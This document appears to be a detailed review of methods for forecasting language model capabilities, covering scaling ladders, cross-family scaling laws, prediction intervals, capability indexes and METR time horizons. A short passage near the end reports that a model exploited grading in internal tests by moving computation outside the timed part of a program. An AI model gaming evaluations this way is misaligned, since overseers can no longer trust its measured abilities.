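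The choice of intermediate loss also adds uncertainty. Replacing the task loss with ordinary loss on C4 web text cut the prediction error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but raised the error on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0% for the 13-billion-parameter model. A developer choosing between the two losses before training would not have the target model's scores to show which one predicts better.

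Ladders also predict poorly on tests that small models can't do. Bhagia and colleagues counted the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. If the model instead has to pick a letter from a list of options, it needs several billion parameters to do better than chance, so the ladder gives almost no information about the trend. The researchers' errors were also larger when they used the same ladder to predict a 32-billion-parameter model.

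Usually only the developer can train a ladder of smaller models, because outsiders rarely have the data and the recipe. Even for the developer, 1% of a frontier training run is a lot of compute. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, it is 10^24 FLOP, more than twice what the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model used.

Choshen and colleagues studied how many models from the same family a developer needs to predict loss. They recommend at least five, and prefer several small models of different sizes to one large one because a single unusual model can distort the fit. They also suggest using checkpoints from each run, except those from the first 10 billion tokens. For OPT and Pythia, this reduced prediction errors from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

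Finding the unusual model beforehand is hard. Choshen and colleagues predicted each model size from the others to find the one that was hardest to predict. In 58% of cases, removing that model from the fit gave the worst possible forecast of the target. It was hard to predict because it contained information that the others lacked.

### Fitting one line to every family

A forecaster can't use a ladder without other models from the same family to test. The simplest alternative is to fit one log-odds line to each benchmark, with the same intercept and slope for models from every family. David Owen's 2024 study, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, used this kind of trend with 36 models. The line applies to any model whose compute is known, including the first model of a new family. But it gives the same forecast for any two models with the same compute, even if one has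 a more efficient training recipe.

In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Owen's method on larger public models that they had left out of the fit, averaging the errors over the six benchmarks of an older public leaderboard. A single line for all families missed by 2.6 points for one family and 13.8 for another. When each family had its own intercept, estimated from its smallest model, but shared the same slope, the error was 0.8 points for one family and still 9.1 for others.

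Fitting a single line to several families can also give the wrong slope when every family has the same slope. Suppose three families each gain 0.5 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, and each has two models, one using ten times as much compute as the other. Each model in the second family uses ten times as much compute as its counterpart in the first, and the second family is 0.4 log-odds better at equal compute. The third family differs from the second in the same way. A line fitted to all six models has a slope of 0.79, because the larger families also have better recipes and the fit attributes that improvement to compute.

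If the biggest model in the third family scores 33%, that family's own slope predicts 57% after two more tenfold steps, while the single line predicts 71%.

### Borrowing part of a loss curve

To see which parts of a trend carry over between families, Choshen and colleagues collected losses from 485 pretrained models in more than 40 families, including Pythia, OPT, BLOOM, Mamba and GPT-3. They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws of the Chinchilla form, writing the prefactors and the floor as exponentials so that they stay positive:

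L = e^E + e^A/N^α + e^B/D^β

All five parameters varied between families, often dramatically. In one extreme case, β was above 4, compared with 0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla fit.

Some of this variation probably comes from the fitting, since two fits to the same DeepMind runs gave values of B that differed fivefold. Choshen and colleagues also found that A and α lie close to a straight line across families, as do B and β, though with more exceptions. Three statistical components explain 99.49% of the variance in the five parameters.

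A short calculation suggests one reason. The size term e^A/N^α equals e^(A − α ln N). If most families have a similar size term, c, at some typical model size N₀, then

A = ln c + α ln N₀

The relationship between ln A and α is a straight line with slope ln N₀. Each fit has to match the losses at the sizes the developer trained, so a family with a high α also needs a high A. Copying A from one family and α from another would break this relationship and could produce a very inaccurate curve, so a forecaster should take both from the same family.

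Choshen and colleagues argue that forecasts can't be expected to get much below about 4% error, because random variation between training runs can change the loss by nearly that much. The largest published difference they cite is 3.5%, from repeated training of BERT, an older and much smaller language model. A 4% limit looks too pessimistic for modern models, since Shukor and colleagues' forecasts had an average error of about 1.4%.

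In their most direct test of borrowing, they fixed A and α at values from an earlier study by Muennighoff and colleagues. They then estimated the other three parameters from the training run of one small model in the target family and predicted the loss of the family's largest model. This worked for most families, but not for T5-Pile, whose architecture has separate parts for reading and writing text.

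| Target | Model used for the fit | Increase in size | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 1 billion parameters | 7 times | under 1% |
| OPT-175B | 30 billion parameters | 6 times | 15% |
| OPT-175B | 13 billion parameters | 13 times | 25% |
| OPT-175B | under 10 billion parameters | over 20 times | 37% |

Each OPT row is a separate prediction from one model. Within OPT, error grows with distance. But distance can't explain the difference between the families, because OLMo's sevenfold step produced a tiny error while OPT's sixfold step produced a large one.

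The borrowed size term can't easily explain the error either. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, this term falls by only 0.05 between 30 billion and 175 billion parameters, while a 15% error on a loss of 2 is 0.3. Unless OPT's size term is several times larger than Chinchilla's, most of the error must come from the three parameters estimated from a single OPT run. OPT is also one of the families whose forecasts improved greatly when the first 10 billion tokens were excluded, which suggests that noisy early training distorted the fit.

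A scaling law fitted to the four smallest OPT models predicted the largest with an error of less than 10%, better than the three forecasts that borrowed a size term from another family. Two of those three had larger errors than the 18% average from not extrapolating at all.

### Shared slopes and separate starting points

*Sloth* applies the same idea to benchmark scores. It assumes that a few hidden skills determine a model's scores, that every family's skills grow at the same rate with scale, and that families differ only in their starting levels. For a model with s parameters and t training tokens, it has three equations:

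score = g + (1 − g) × S(h)

h = b + λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

θ_k = α_fk + β_k1 log s + β_k2 log t + β_k3 (log s × log t)

S is an S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into a score, and g is the score from guessing. Each θ_k is a skill. The weights λ and the constant b are specific to the benchmark and show which skills it tests. The intercept α_fk is specific to family f and absorbs the effects of its data, architecture and post-training. The slopes β are the same for every family.

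With 12 benchmarks and three skills, the method adds only three parameters for each new family, while a method with a separate intercept for every family on every benchmark adds 12. For 30 families, the two methods need 159 and 396 parameters in total. Testing one model is enough to estimate a family's three intercepts, because that model has up to 12 scores.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on families such as Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Yi 1.5. For each one, they fitted the equations to all the other families and the smallest model of the test family, then predicted the bigger models. When testing a base family, they also left its instruction-tuned version out of the fit, and vice versa.

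Sloth's errors were similar to or lower than those of a version without shared skills, in which each benchmark has its own trend. On the older leaderboard, that version's average error was 1.3 points for one family and 7.7 for another. A second experiment included the two smallest models of the test family in the fit, which let competing methods estimate a separate slope for it. The results were much the same, so a slope from two models apparently added little to the data from the other families.

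Bhagia and colleagues object that combining families makes predictions less accurate for guiding one family's pretraining. Their ladder of small models is probably the better tool for that purpose, since it tests the developer's actual data mixture before the large training run. Sloth is for people who can't train a ladder, and it can predict a 70-billion-parameter model's scores from the public scores of an 8-billion-parameter one.

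Maia Polo and colleagues also predicted scores on tests that few models had taken. They estimated the skills of Llama 3 70B without using its scores, then used a curve relating skills to HumanEval scores to forecast its coding score fairly accurately. AgentBench is the kind of test that safety evaluators care about most, but its data were so scarce that the researchers had to remove the family intercepts to avoid overfitting, which meant treating every family alike.

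In most cases, Sloth still needs at least one tested model from the family. Its most accurate version replaces the fixed S-curve with a small neural network, which is not guaranteed to give sensible predictions for a model much stronger than those it was fitted to.

### Prediction intervals

A forecast of 70% is hard to use without knowing whether 60% would be surprising. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), by several of the same researchers, extends Sloth to produce prediction intervals. It keeps the same equation for skills but treats each family's intercepts as draws from a normal distribution estimated from all families together. With this approach, called partial pooling, a family's intercepts stay close to the average when it has only a few scores and move closer to what its own scores imply when it has many.

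The scores themselves also vary randomly around the trend. If the expected score is μ, the variance of the actual score is

μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ)

where φ is large for benchmarks that follow the trend closely. To construct an interval, the method repeatedly draws plausible values for the shared parameters, for the family's intercepts and for the random scatter, and calculates a score each time. The middle 95% of those scores is the prediction interval.

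The data cover 285 models from 170 families, with fine-tuned versions counted as separate families. There are fewer than two models per family on average, so most families provide little information about their own slopes. The fit produced four skills, each tied to one benchmark. The distribution of family intercepts has a standard deviation of 1 for each skill, so differences between families can be expressed as differences in scale. The table shows how much bigger an average family's model would have to be, or how much more text it would need, to match a model from a family one standard deviation above average. The figures are for models near 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens.

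| Skill | Equivalent increase in parameters | Equivalent increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (HellaSwag) | 3.3 times | 14 times |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 4.6 times | 9 times |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | about 190 times | 22 times |

Scale matters a lot for commonsense, so other families are a good guide to how a bigger model will do. For instruction following, differences between families are much larger than the effect of any realistic change in size. The figure of 190 is rough, because the standard error of the slope behind it is more than a quarter of the slope itself, but it is consistent with the usual view that instruction following comes mainly from post-training.

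The paper tested 95% intervals on models including Qwen 2 72B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 9B, excluding each model from the fit but including smaller models from its family. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores, which is encouraging but only a loose check of a 95% claim. Ten held-out models and 12 benchmarks give at most 120 intervals, of which about six should miss if the method is right. A model that does better than expected on one benchmark often does so on others too, so the results are far from independent. Intervals can also contain nearly every score just because they are too wide.

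Most of the intervals were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR were wide because scores on these two benchmarks don't rise steadily with model size. The width came mainly from random scatter in the scores and much less from uncertainty about the parameters, so adding more reference families would do little to narrow the intervals. The method may underestimate the uncertainty about the parameters, though, because it treats families as independent even though many are modified copies of the same base models.

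Comparing the two methods shows how uncertain the shared slopes are. Both can calculate the best way to spend a fixed amount of compute on a chosen skill. These are their recommendations for 10^21 FLOP:

| Skill | *Sloth* | Latent-variable framework |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.93 billion parameters, 0.18 trillion tokens | 0.07 billion parameters, 2.39 trillion tokens |
| Commonsense | 0.16 billion parameters, 1.04 trillion tokens | 1.12 billion parameters, 0.15 trillion tokens |

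The two methods give opposite recommendations for both skills, even though they use overlapping data and the same equation for skills. For mathematics, this is partly because Sloth's skill also covers other kinds of reasoning. A more general cause may be that models in a family are often trained on the same number of tokens. That would make it hard to separate the effect of tokens from other differences between families, and the two methods separate them differently.

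This ambiguity matters less for forecasts of a larger model in the same family trained on the same amount of text, because the forecast then depends mainly on the size slope. It matters more when a developer plans to change the balance between model size and training tokens.

### Partial pooling of a slope

Neither method allows a family to have its own slope, and the latent-variable paper lists this as future work. A calculation can show the effect of pooling slopes. Suppose other families gain an average of 0.8 log-odds on a benchmark per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between families. The new family has two small models, and the line through them has a slope of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.3. Two models tenfold apart in compute that score near 50% on a 90-question test would give about this standard error.

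Partial pooling weights each source by one over its variance:

weight of the other families = (1/0.2²) / (1/0.2² + 1/0.3²) = 25 / 36.1 = 0.69

combined slope = 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.4 = 0.68

standard deviation = 1/√36.1 = 0.17

The combined estimate is more precise than an estimate from either source alone. To see how it affects a forecast, suppose the family's larger model scores 50% and the target model will have 100 times as much compute.

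| Source of the slope | Slope | Predicted score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New family only | 0.40 | 69% | 41% to 88% |
| Other families only | 0.80 | 83% | 69% to 92% |
| Partial pooling | 0.68 | 79% | 67% to 88% |

These ranges include only uncertainty about the slope, so complete ranges would be a little wider. The new family's own data are consistent with almost any outcome, including a bigger model that scores lower than the small one. Pooling data across families rules out the low scores because few known families improve that slowly.

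The weights depend on how much data the new family has. If the test had 900 questions instead of 90, the standard error would fall to about 0.09 and the combined slope would be 0.47, close to the family's own estimate.

The weight given to other families also depends on how much the true slopes vary between families, which is easy to overestimate because part of the variation in measured slopes is noise. If measured slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each has a standard error of 0.15, the true spread is √(0.2² − 0.15²) = 0.13, and the other families should get more weight than if it were 0.2. Real spreads may be larger than in this example. The slopes that Ruan and colleagues measured for five families on their general capability dimension ranged from 0.13 to 0.52, with a standard deviation of more than half the average. With a spread that large, the other families should get much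 less weight.

### When the new family is different

The calculation assumes that the new family is a typical draw from the same distribution as the others, which may not hold if it has a new architecture or an unusual dataset. The next table keeps the same weights and shows the average result for different true slopes. The typical error of the family's own estimate is 0.3 in every row.

| True slope | Average pooled estimate | Typical error of pooled estimate | How often the 95% range contains the true slope |
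|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.09 | over 99% |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 98% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 17% |

Pooling is more accurate than using the family's own data when the true slope is within about 0.4 (two standard deviations) of the average. At a true slope of 0.4, the typical errors are about equal, but the pooled estimate is almost always too high and its range is too narrow. At a true slope of 0.2, the pooled forecast for the target would be about 77%, but the model would actually score 60%.

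The data in the example are not enough to detect the problem. The new family's estimate is 0.4 below the average, and ordinary variation and noise together have a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36. A gap of 0.4 or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

An average and a standard deviation can also hide separate groups of families. Suppose there are ten reference families, eight with a slope of 0.9 and two with a slope of 0.4. The average is still 0.8 and the standard deviation still 0.2, so the calculation above again gives 0.68, even though no family has a slope near that value.

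A forecaster who knows about the two groups would start with a 20% chance that the new family belongs to the slow one. A measured slope of 0.4 is four times as likely in a slow family as in a fast one, which raises that chance to 50%. The target should then score either 69% or 86%, depending on its group, so a single bell-shaped range centered on 79% describes neither possibility well.

Knowing the cause of the slow slopes would help even more. If both slow families used an unusual form of attention and the target uses it too, the forecaster should compare the target with those two and ignore the other eight.

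When the cause is unknown, a better experiment can settle the question. If the developer's two small models differed in compute by a factor of 100 instead of 10, the standard error of the slope would fall from 0.3 to about 0.15. The same measured slope of 0.4 would then imply about a 98% chance that the family is slow.

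## Do calibrations fitted to earlier models hold for later ones?

Even if a new model family resembles its reference families, it comes later, and over time developers change their training methods and benchmarks become less informative. Companies also choose which models to release. A back-test can show how much these factors affect predictions by fitting a method to earlier models, predicting the scores of later ones, and comparing the predictions with the actual scores.

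### The score a compute budget can reach

Zhang and colleagues ran a large back-test of their S-curves on open models. Each curve, which they call a capability boundary, estimates the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given pretraining compute.

An ordinary fit treats misses above and below the curve alike, so the curve runs through the middle of the data. Zhang and colleagues used quantile regression, in which a model above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve to the total penalty, and a model below adds 0.02 times its distance. If 100 models used about the same compute and five lie above the curve, raising the curve by one point reduces the penalty by 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 and adds 95 × 0.02 = 1.9, so the curve moves up. When only two models lie above it, the reduction and the addition are both 1.96, so the curve stops rising.

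The best score at each amount of compute would be simpler to follow, but it tends to rise with the number of models people train, and one odd model can set it. For example, a modified 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BBH and 48% on the hardest MATH problems. The next-best scores among models with the same base were 36% and 8%.

The main data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website that tested thousands of open models on six benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues grouped the models into four periods, ending in June 2024, September 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They fitted the curves to each period and tested them on the next, using only the range of compute that both periods covered. The test therefore measures the effect of time without extrapolating to larger models.

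On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two points of the intended 98%. That is a loose standard, because it allows anything from no models above the curve to twice the intended number. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points for the S-curve and 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. Accounting for compute reduced the error, but the flat line's error was also small because any high boundary will have few models above it.

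The boundary for the hardest MATH problems kept rising, and the IFEval boundary rose less in the earliest comparison. Zhang and colleagues then tested another 2,400 open models that were missing from the leaderboard, released from April 2024 to March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best new scores on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were again on MATH, mostly among models with a lot of compute.

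They also estimated the top-2% score by model size and date. The table compares their estimates for 13-billion-parameter models with the boundary at 10^24 FLOP.

| Benchmark | 13 billion parameters, earliest models | 13 billion parameters, latest models | Any size, 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 3% | 94% | 54% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 56% |

A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the last two columns describe roughly similar models. The columns nearly match on MMLU-Pro but differ by 40 points on MATH. The big rise in MMLU-Pro over time probably reflects developers training models of this size on far more text. Post-training raises scores most on MATH and IFEval and little on the other benchmarks, which may be why the boundaries for MATH and IFEval moved.

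### One scale for models with secret compute

Developers of frontier models often keep their compute secret, so forecasters rely on release dates and on indexes that combine many benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes the best-known index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. The ECI uses the same formula as Ho and colleagues, in which the log-odds of a score equal a slope times the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

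Suppose benchmarks X and Y have difficulties of 130 and 150 and a slope of 0.1 per index point. An old model that scores 50% on X has a capability of 130. A newer model that scores 88% on X and 50% on Y has a capability of 150 by either benchmark. The newest model, tested only on Y, scores 73% and has a capability of 160. The oldest and newest models were never tested on the same benchmark, but the model between them links their scores. In practice, the software estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once.

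Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and requires at least four benchmark results per model. Adding models or benchmarks can shift older scores slightly. Some results come from developers, who may report only favorable ones, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

A forecast fitted to scores on Epoch AI's index before the 90% speed-up of April 2024 would have been too low for Gemini 3 Pro. The best score rose from 110.0 in January 2022, for Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, to 127.3 in April 2024, for GPT-4 Turbo, or 7.9 points a year. Extending that line to 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, gives a prediction of about 140, but the model scored 154. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a miss of 14 points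 is nearly three doublings.

The older trend is uncertain. It starts at Megatron-Turing, whose score has an interval of 94 to 127. If the line started instead at GPT-3.5, which scored 118.6 and which the table dates to March 2022, the rise would be only 4.2 points a year. The later rise of 16.6 points a year would then be about four times as fast.

METR's time horizon also began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up in its index roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. But the two measures are not independent evidence of a speed-up, because both rely heavily on tasks a computer can check, which are also the easiest to train on with reinforcement learning.

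### Anthropic's trend line

Anthropic calculates AECI, its in-house index, from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It published the trend in April 2026 in the system card (a developer's technical report on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores of its best models, with a break between them. If the break is at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it is at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, but this higher estimate depends on a single new model.

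Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted one line to the eight best models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year, and measured both new models against it. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month ahead and within the error bars.

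Release dates can't explain the difference between models announced nine days apart. Commentators at the time suspected that Mythos Preview was larger than the Opus models. If so, a trend based on compute might have predicted both scores. Anthropic also warned in the system card that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely (Donahue, 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*).

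Judging by later models, the line seems to have been out of date. Adding 13.6 points a year to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 points in June 2024 gives about 163 for November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, scored 179. Anthropic may have refitted the index in the meantime, but that is unlikely to explain the 16-point gap.

METR examined the speed-up from inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a factor of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Those models also make it hard to argue that AECI jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at an unchanged rate. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D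 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who sees only public models could still argue this.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look more dramatic.

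Whether a model is ahead of trend also depends on the comparison, since it can be months ahead of its developer's own trend but close to the industry's. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cites a graph by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos Preview is not far off the trend in ECI. That trend includes other companies' models, and Naam thinks much of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with them.

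### METR's time horizon and its limits

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then tested models on the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits an S-curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

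For Claude Opus 4.6, METR measured a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. The tenfold gap means the model's log-odds of success fall by only about 0.41 each time the task length doubles. An error of 10 percentage points in success rates near 50% would therefore double or halve the horizon.

The intervals are correspondingly wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ends. METR's David Rein said the measurement is "extremely noisy".

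Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate because people need a long time to complete them. Most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. METR (2026) says the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. It left out some models because they were no longer public and others because they had been far from the frontier at release.

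The next update came on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate capability model to the time horizons, along with diagnostics and robustness checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. If METR estimates task lengths instead of timing people, a twofold error in those estimates can become a twofold error in the horizon.

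Models kept improving exponentially on some of METR's measures but did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A time-horizon forecast therefore mainly predicts performance on tasks that software can grade. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that METR's paper lists other ways its tasks differ from ordinary work, such as having no interaction with other agents and few penalties for mistakes. Witkin also argues that the sample of people METR timed was small and biased. That would distort the horizons in hours, but it would affect the growth rate less if the distortion were the same for short and long tasks.

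### Forecasts made before the test

Few forecasters publish a specific number before a frontier model takes a test. Donahue published one for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, before METR had measured it. He calculated an index from developers' reported benchmark scores and fitted a line from it to the logarithm of METR's time horizon. When he predicted each of 14 reasoning-era models from a line fitted to the other 13, the median error was 9%. For Mythos Preview, he predicted a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours.

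The table compares this forecast with three others. The release-date forecast was calculated afterwards, starting from Opus 4.5's 4.9-hour horizon in November 2025 and doubling it every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's plot. The SWE-bench Verified forecast comes from comments on *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, a LessWrong discussion.

| Basis of the forecast for Mythos Preview | Success rate | Predicted horizon | METR's result |
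|---|---|---|---|
| Donahue's index | 50% | 16 hours | about 16 hours |
| Median of six single benchmarks | 50% | 10.5 hours | about 16 hours |
| Release date | 50% | 10.5 hours | about 16 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified alone | 50% | 68 hours | about 16 hours |
| Donahue's index | 80% | 2.7 hours | about 4 hours |

The exact match at 50% is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's estimate is very uncertain when a model solves nearly every task in the set, as Mythos Preview did. Other curves that Donahue fitted to the same kind of data gave forecasts from 7.7 to 27 hours, although he chose 16 hours as his headline figure beforehand. The comparison at 80% is a better test because METR had more tasks that the model often failed, and there the forecast was about a third too low. For Opus 4.6, the line gave 9 hours, against METR's 12, even though that model was among the 14 used to fit it.

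The 68-hour forecast came from a 5.7-fold jump over Opus 4.6. The commenter who derived the jump doubted it because Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and near the top of a benchmark a small difference in score implies a huge difference in ability.

A conversion rate that works well on one index can fail on another. Epoch AI's rule of thumb was that the time horizon doubles every 5 points, but on Donahue's index the horizon rose 35-fold over 47 points, or about 9 points per doubling. Mythos Preview was 9.6 points above Opus 4.6 on that index, so Epoch AI's rule would have predicted a horizon of about 45 hours for Mythos Preview.

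Forecasts of the pace of progress did worse. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

### From test horizons to real work

Benjamin Todd used AECI to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks lasting 30 to 40 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such estimates with records from inside AI companies and finds the estimates far too high.

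OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of real research tasks that agents completed on their own. Drawing a log-odds line through its figures for two task lengths gives rough horizons:

| Month in 2026 | Success, 2 to 4 hours | Success, 4 to 8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 0.8 hours | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

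In October, the implied 50% horizon was about 15 times shorter than Todd's estimate. But it had grown 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely grew. Naam argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast, and he uses the 80% horizon, which he also puts at 16 minutes. The choice of success rate therefore explains much of the disagreement about growth, though the 80% estimate is imprecise because it comes from a line through two points.

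Some of the gap in level comes from whose times are used. METR's times are for generally skilled people, and an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster, according to Naam. Real tasks can also be ambiguous or impossible. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. A forecaster could still use an index to predict performance on real work, but would need to fit the conversion to results from real work.

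### Why calibrations drift

Training methods change how much capability developers get from the same resources. At OpenAI, pretraining loss barely moved while reinforcement learning raised scores, and the MATH boundary rose at fixed pretraining compute. A prediction interval built from older families doesn't account for such a change, because it is valid only if the new family comes from the same distribution.

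Which trend to extend also depends on what caused a speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain Anthropic's recent speed-up, and estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI assistance in research accounts for about 80% of it. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. If they are right, a trend fitted against total inputs might still hold when one fitted against dates fails. But if AI assistance is the main cause, as METR estimates, better models speed up work on the next ones, and even the trend against inputs will bend.

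Saturated tests make the newest models' scores the least reliable. In the earlier example, a model scoring 98% on benchmark X would have a capability of 169, and one scoring 99% would have 176. One wrong answer in the key per hundred questions could therefore move the estimate by 7 points, more than the gap between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's trend line. Harder benchmarks reduce this error, but they take time to build.

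The number of informative tasks also matters. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for frontier models at the time. One more success among 14 raises the success rate by 7 percentage points. With a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, that increase could lengthen the horizon by up to 60% if those tasks alone determined it.

Most of those tasks were cybersecurity challenges and machine learning problems, which labs also train on for commercial reasons. Such training can raise the horizon without improving other skills as much, even if no test questions leak into the training data. Models can also exploit the grading. Donahue notes that in Anthropic's internal tests, Mythos Preview moved computation outside the timed part of the program.

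Zhang and colleagues tested for leaked questions by comparing models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, with their scores on an older mathematics benchmark. If later models had trained on the published competition questions, they should score higher on AIME 2025 than their older-benchmark scores predict. Across 90 models, the later ones did score slightly higher than predicted, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Leaks are hard to detect from scores alone, and this test would miss one that affected both benchmarks equally.

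Selection affects the data at every stage. Companies hold back some models, as the change from 1.7 to 1.9 in Anthropic's speed-up shows, and METR doesn't measure every release. Donahue estimates that the benchmark scores developers report are on average 1.1 points higher than independent results. Open leaderboards also have gaps, so if a training recipe gives unusually good scores but is rare among the models Zhang and colleagues collected, their boundary will be too low.

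Regular refitting limits these errors. A boundary is out of date if clearly more than 2% of new models score above it. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same curves by testing a subset of models, at about 20% of the cost of testing every model, and 5% for GPQA and MuSR. Their method spreads the subset across the range of compute, which matters because the MATH boundary moved mainly at one end.
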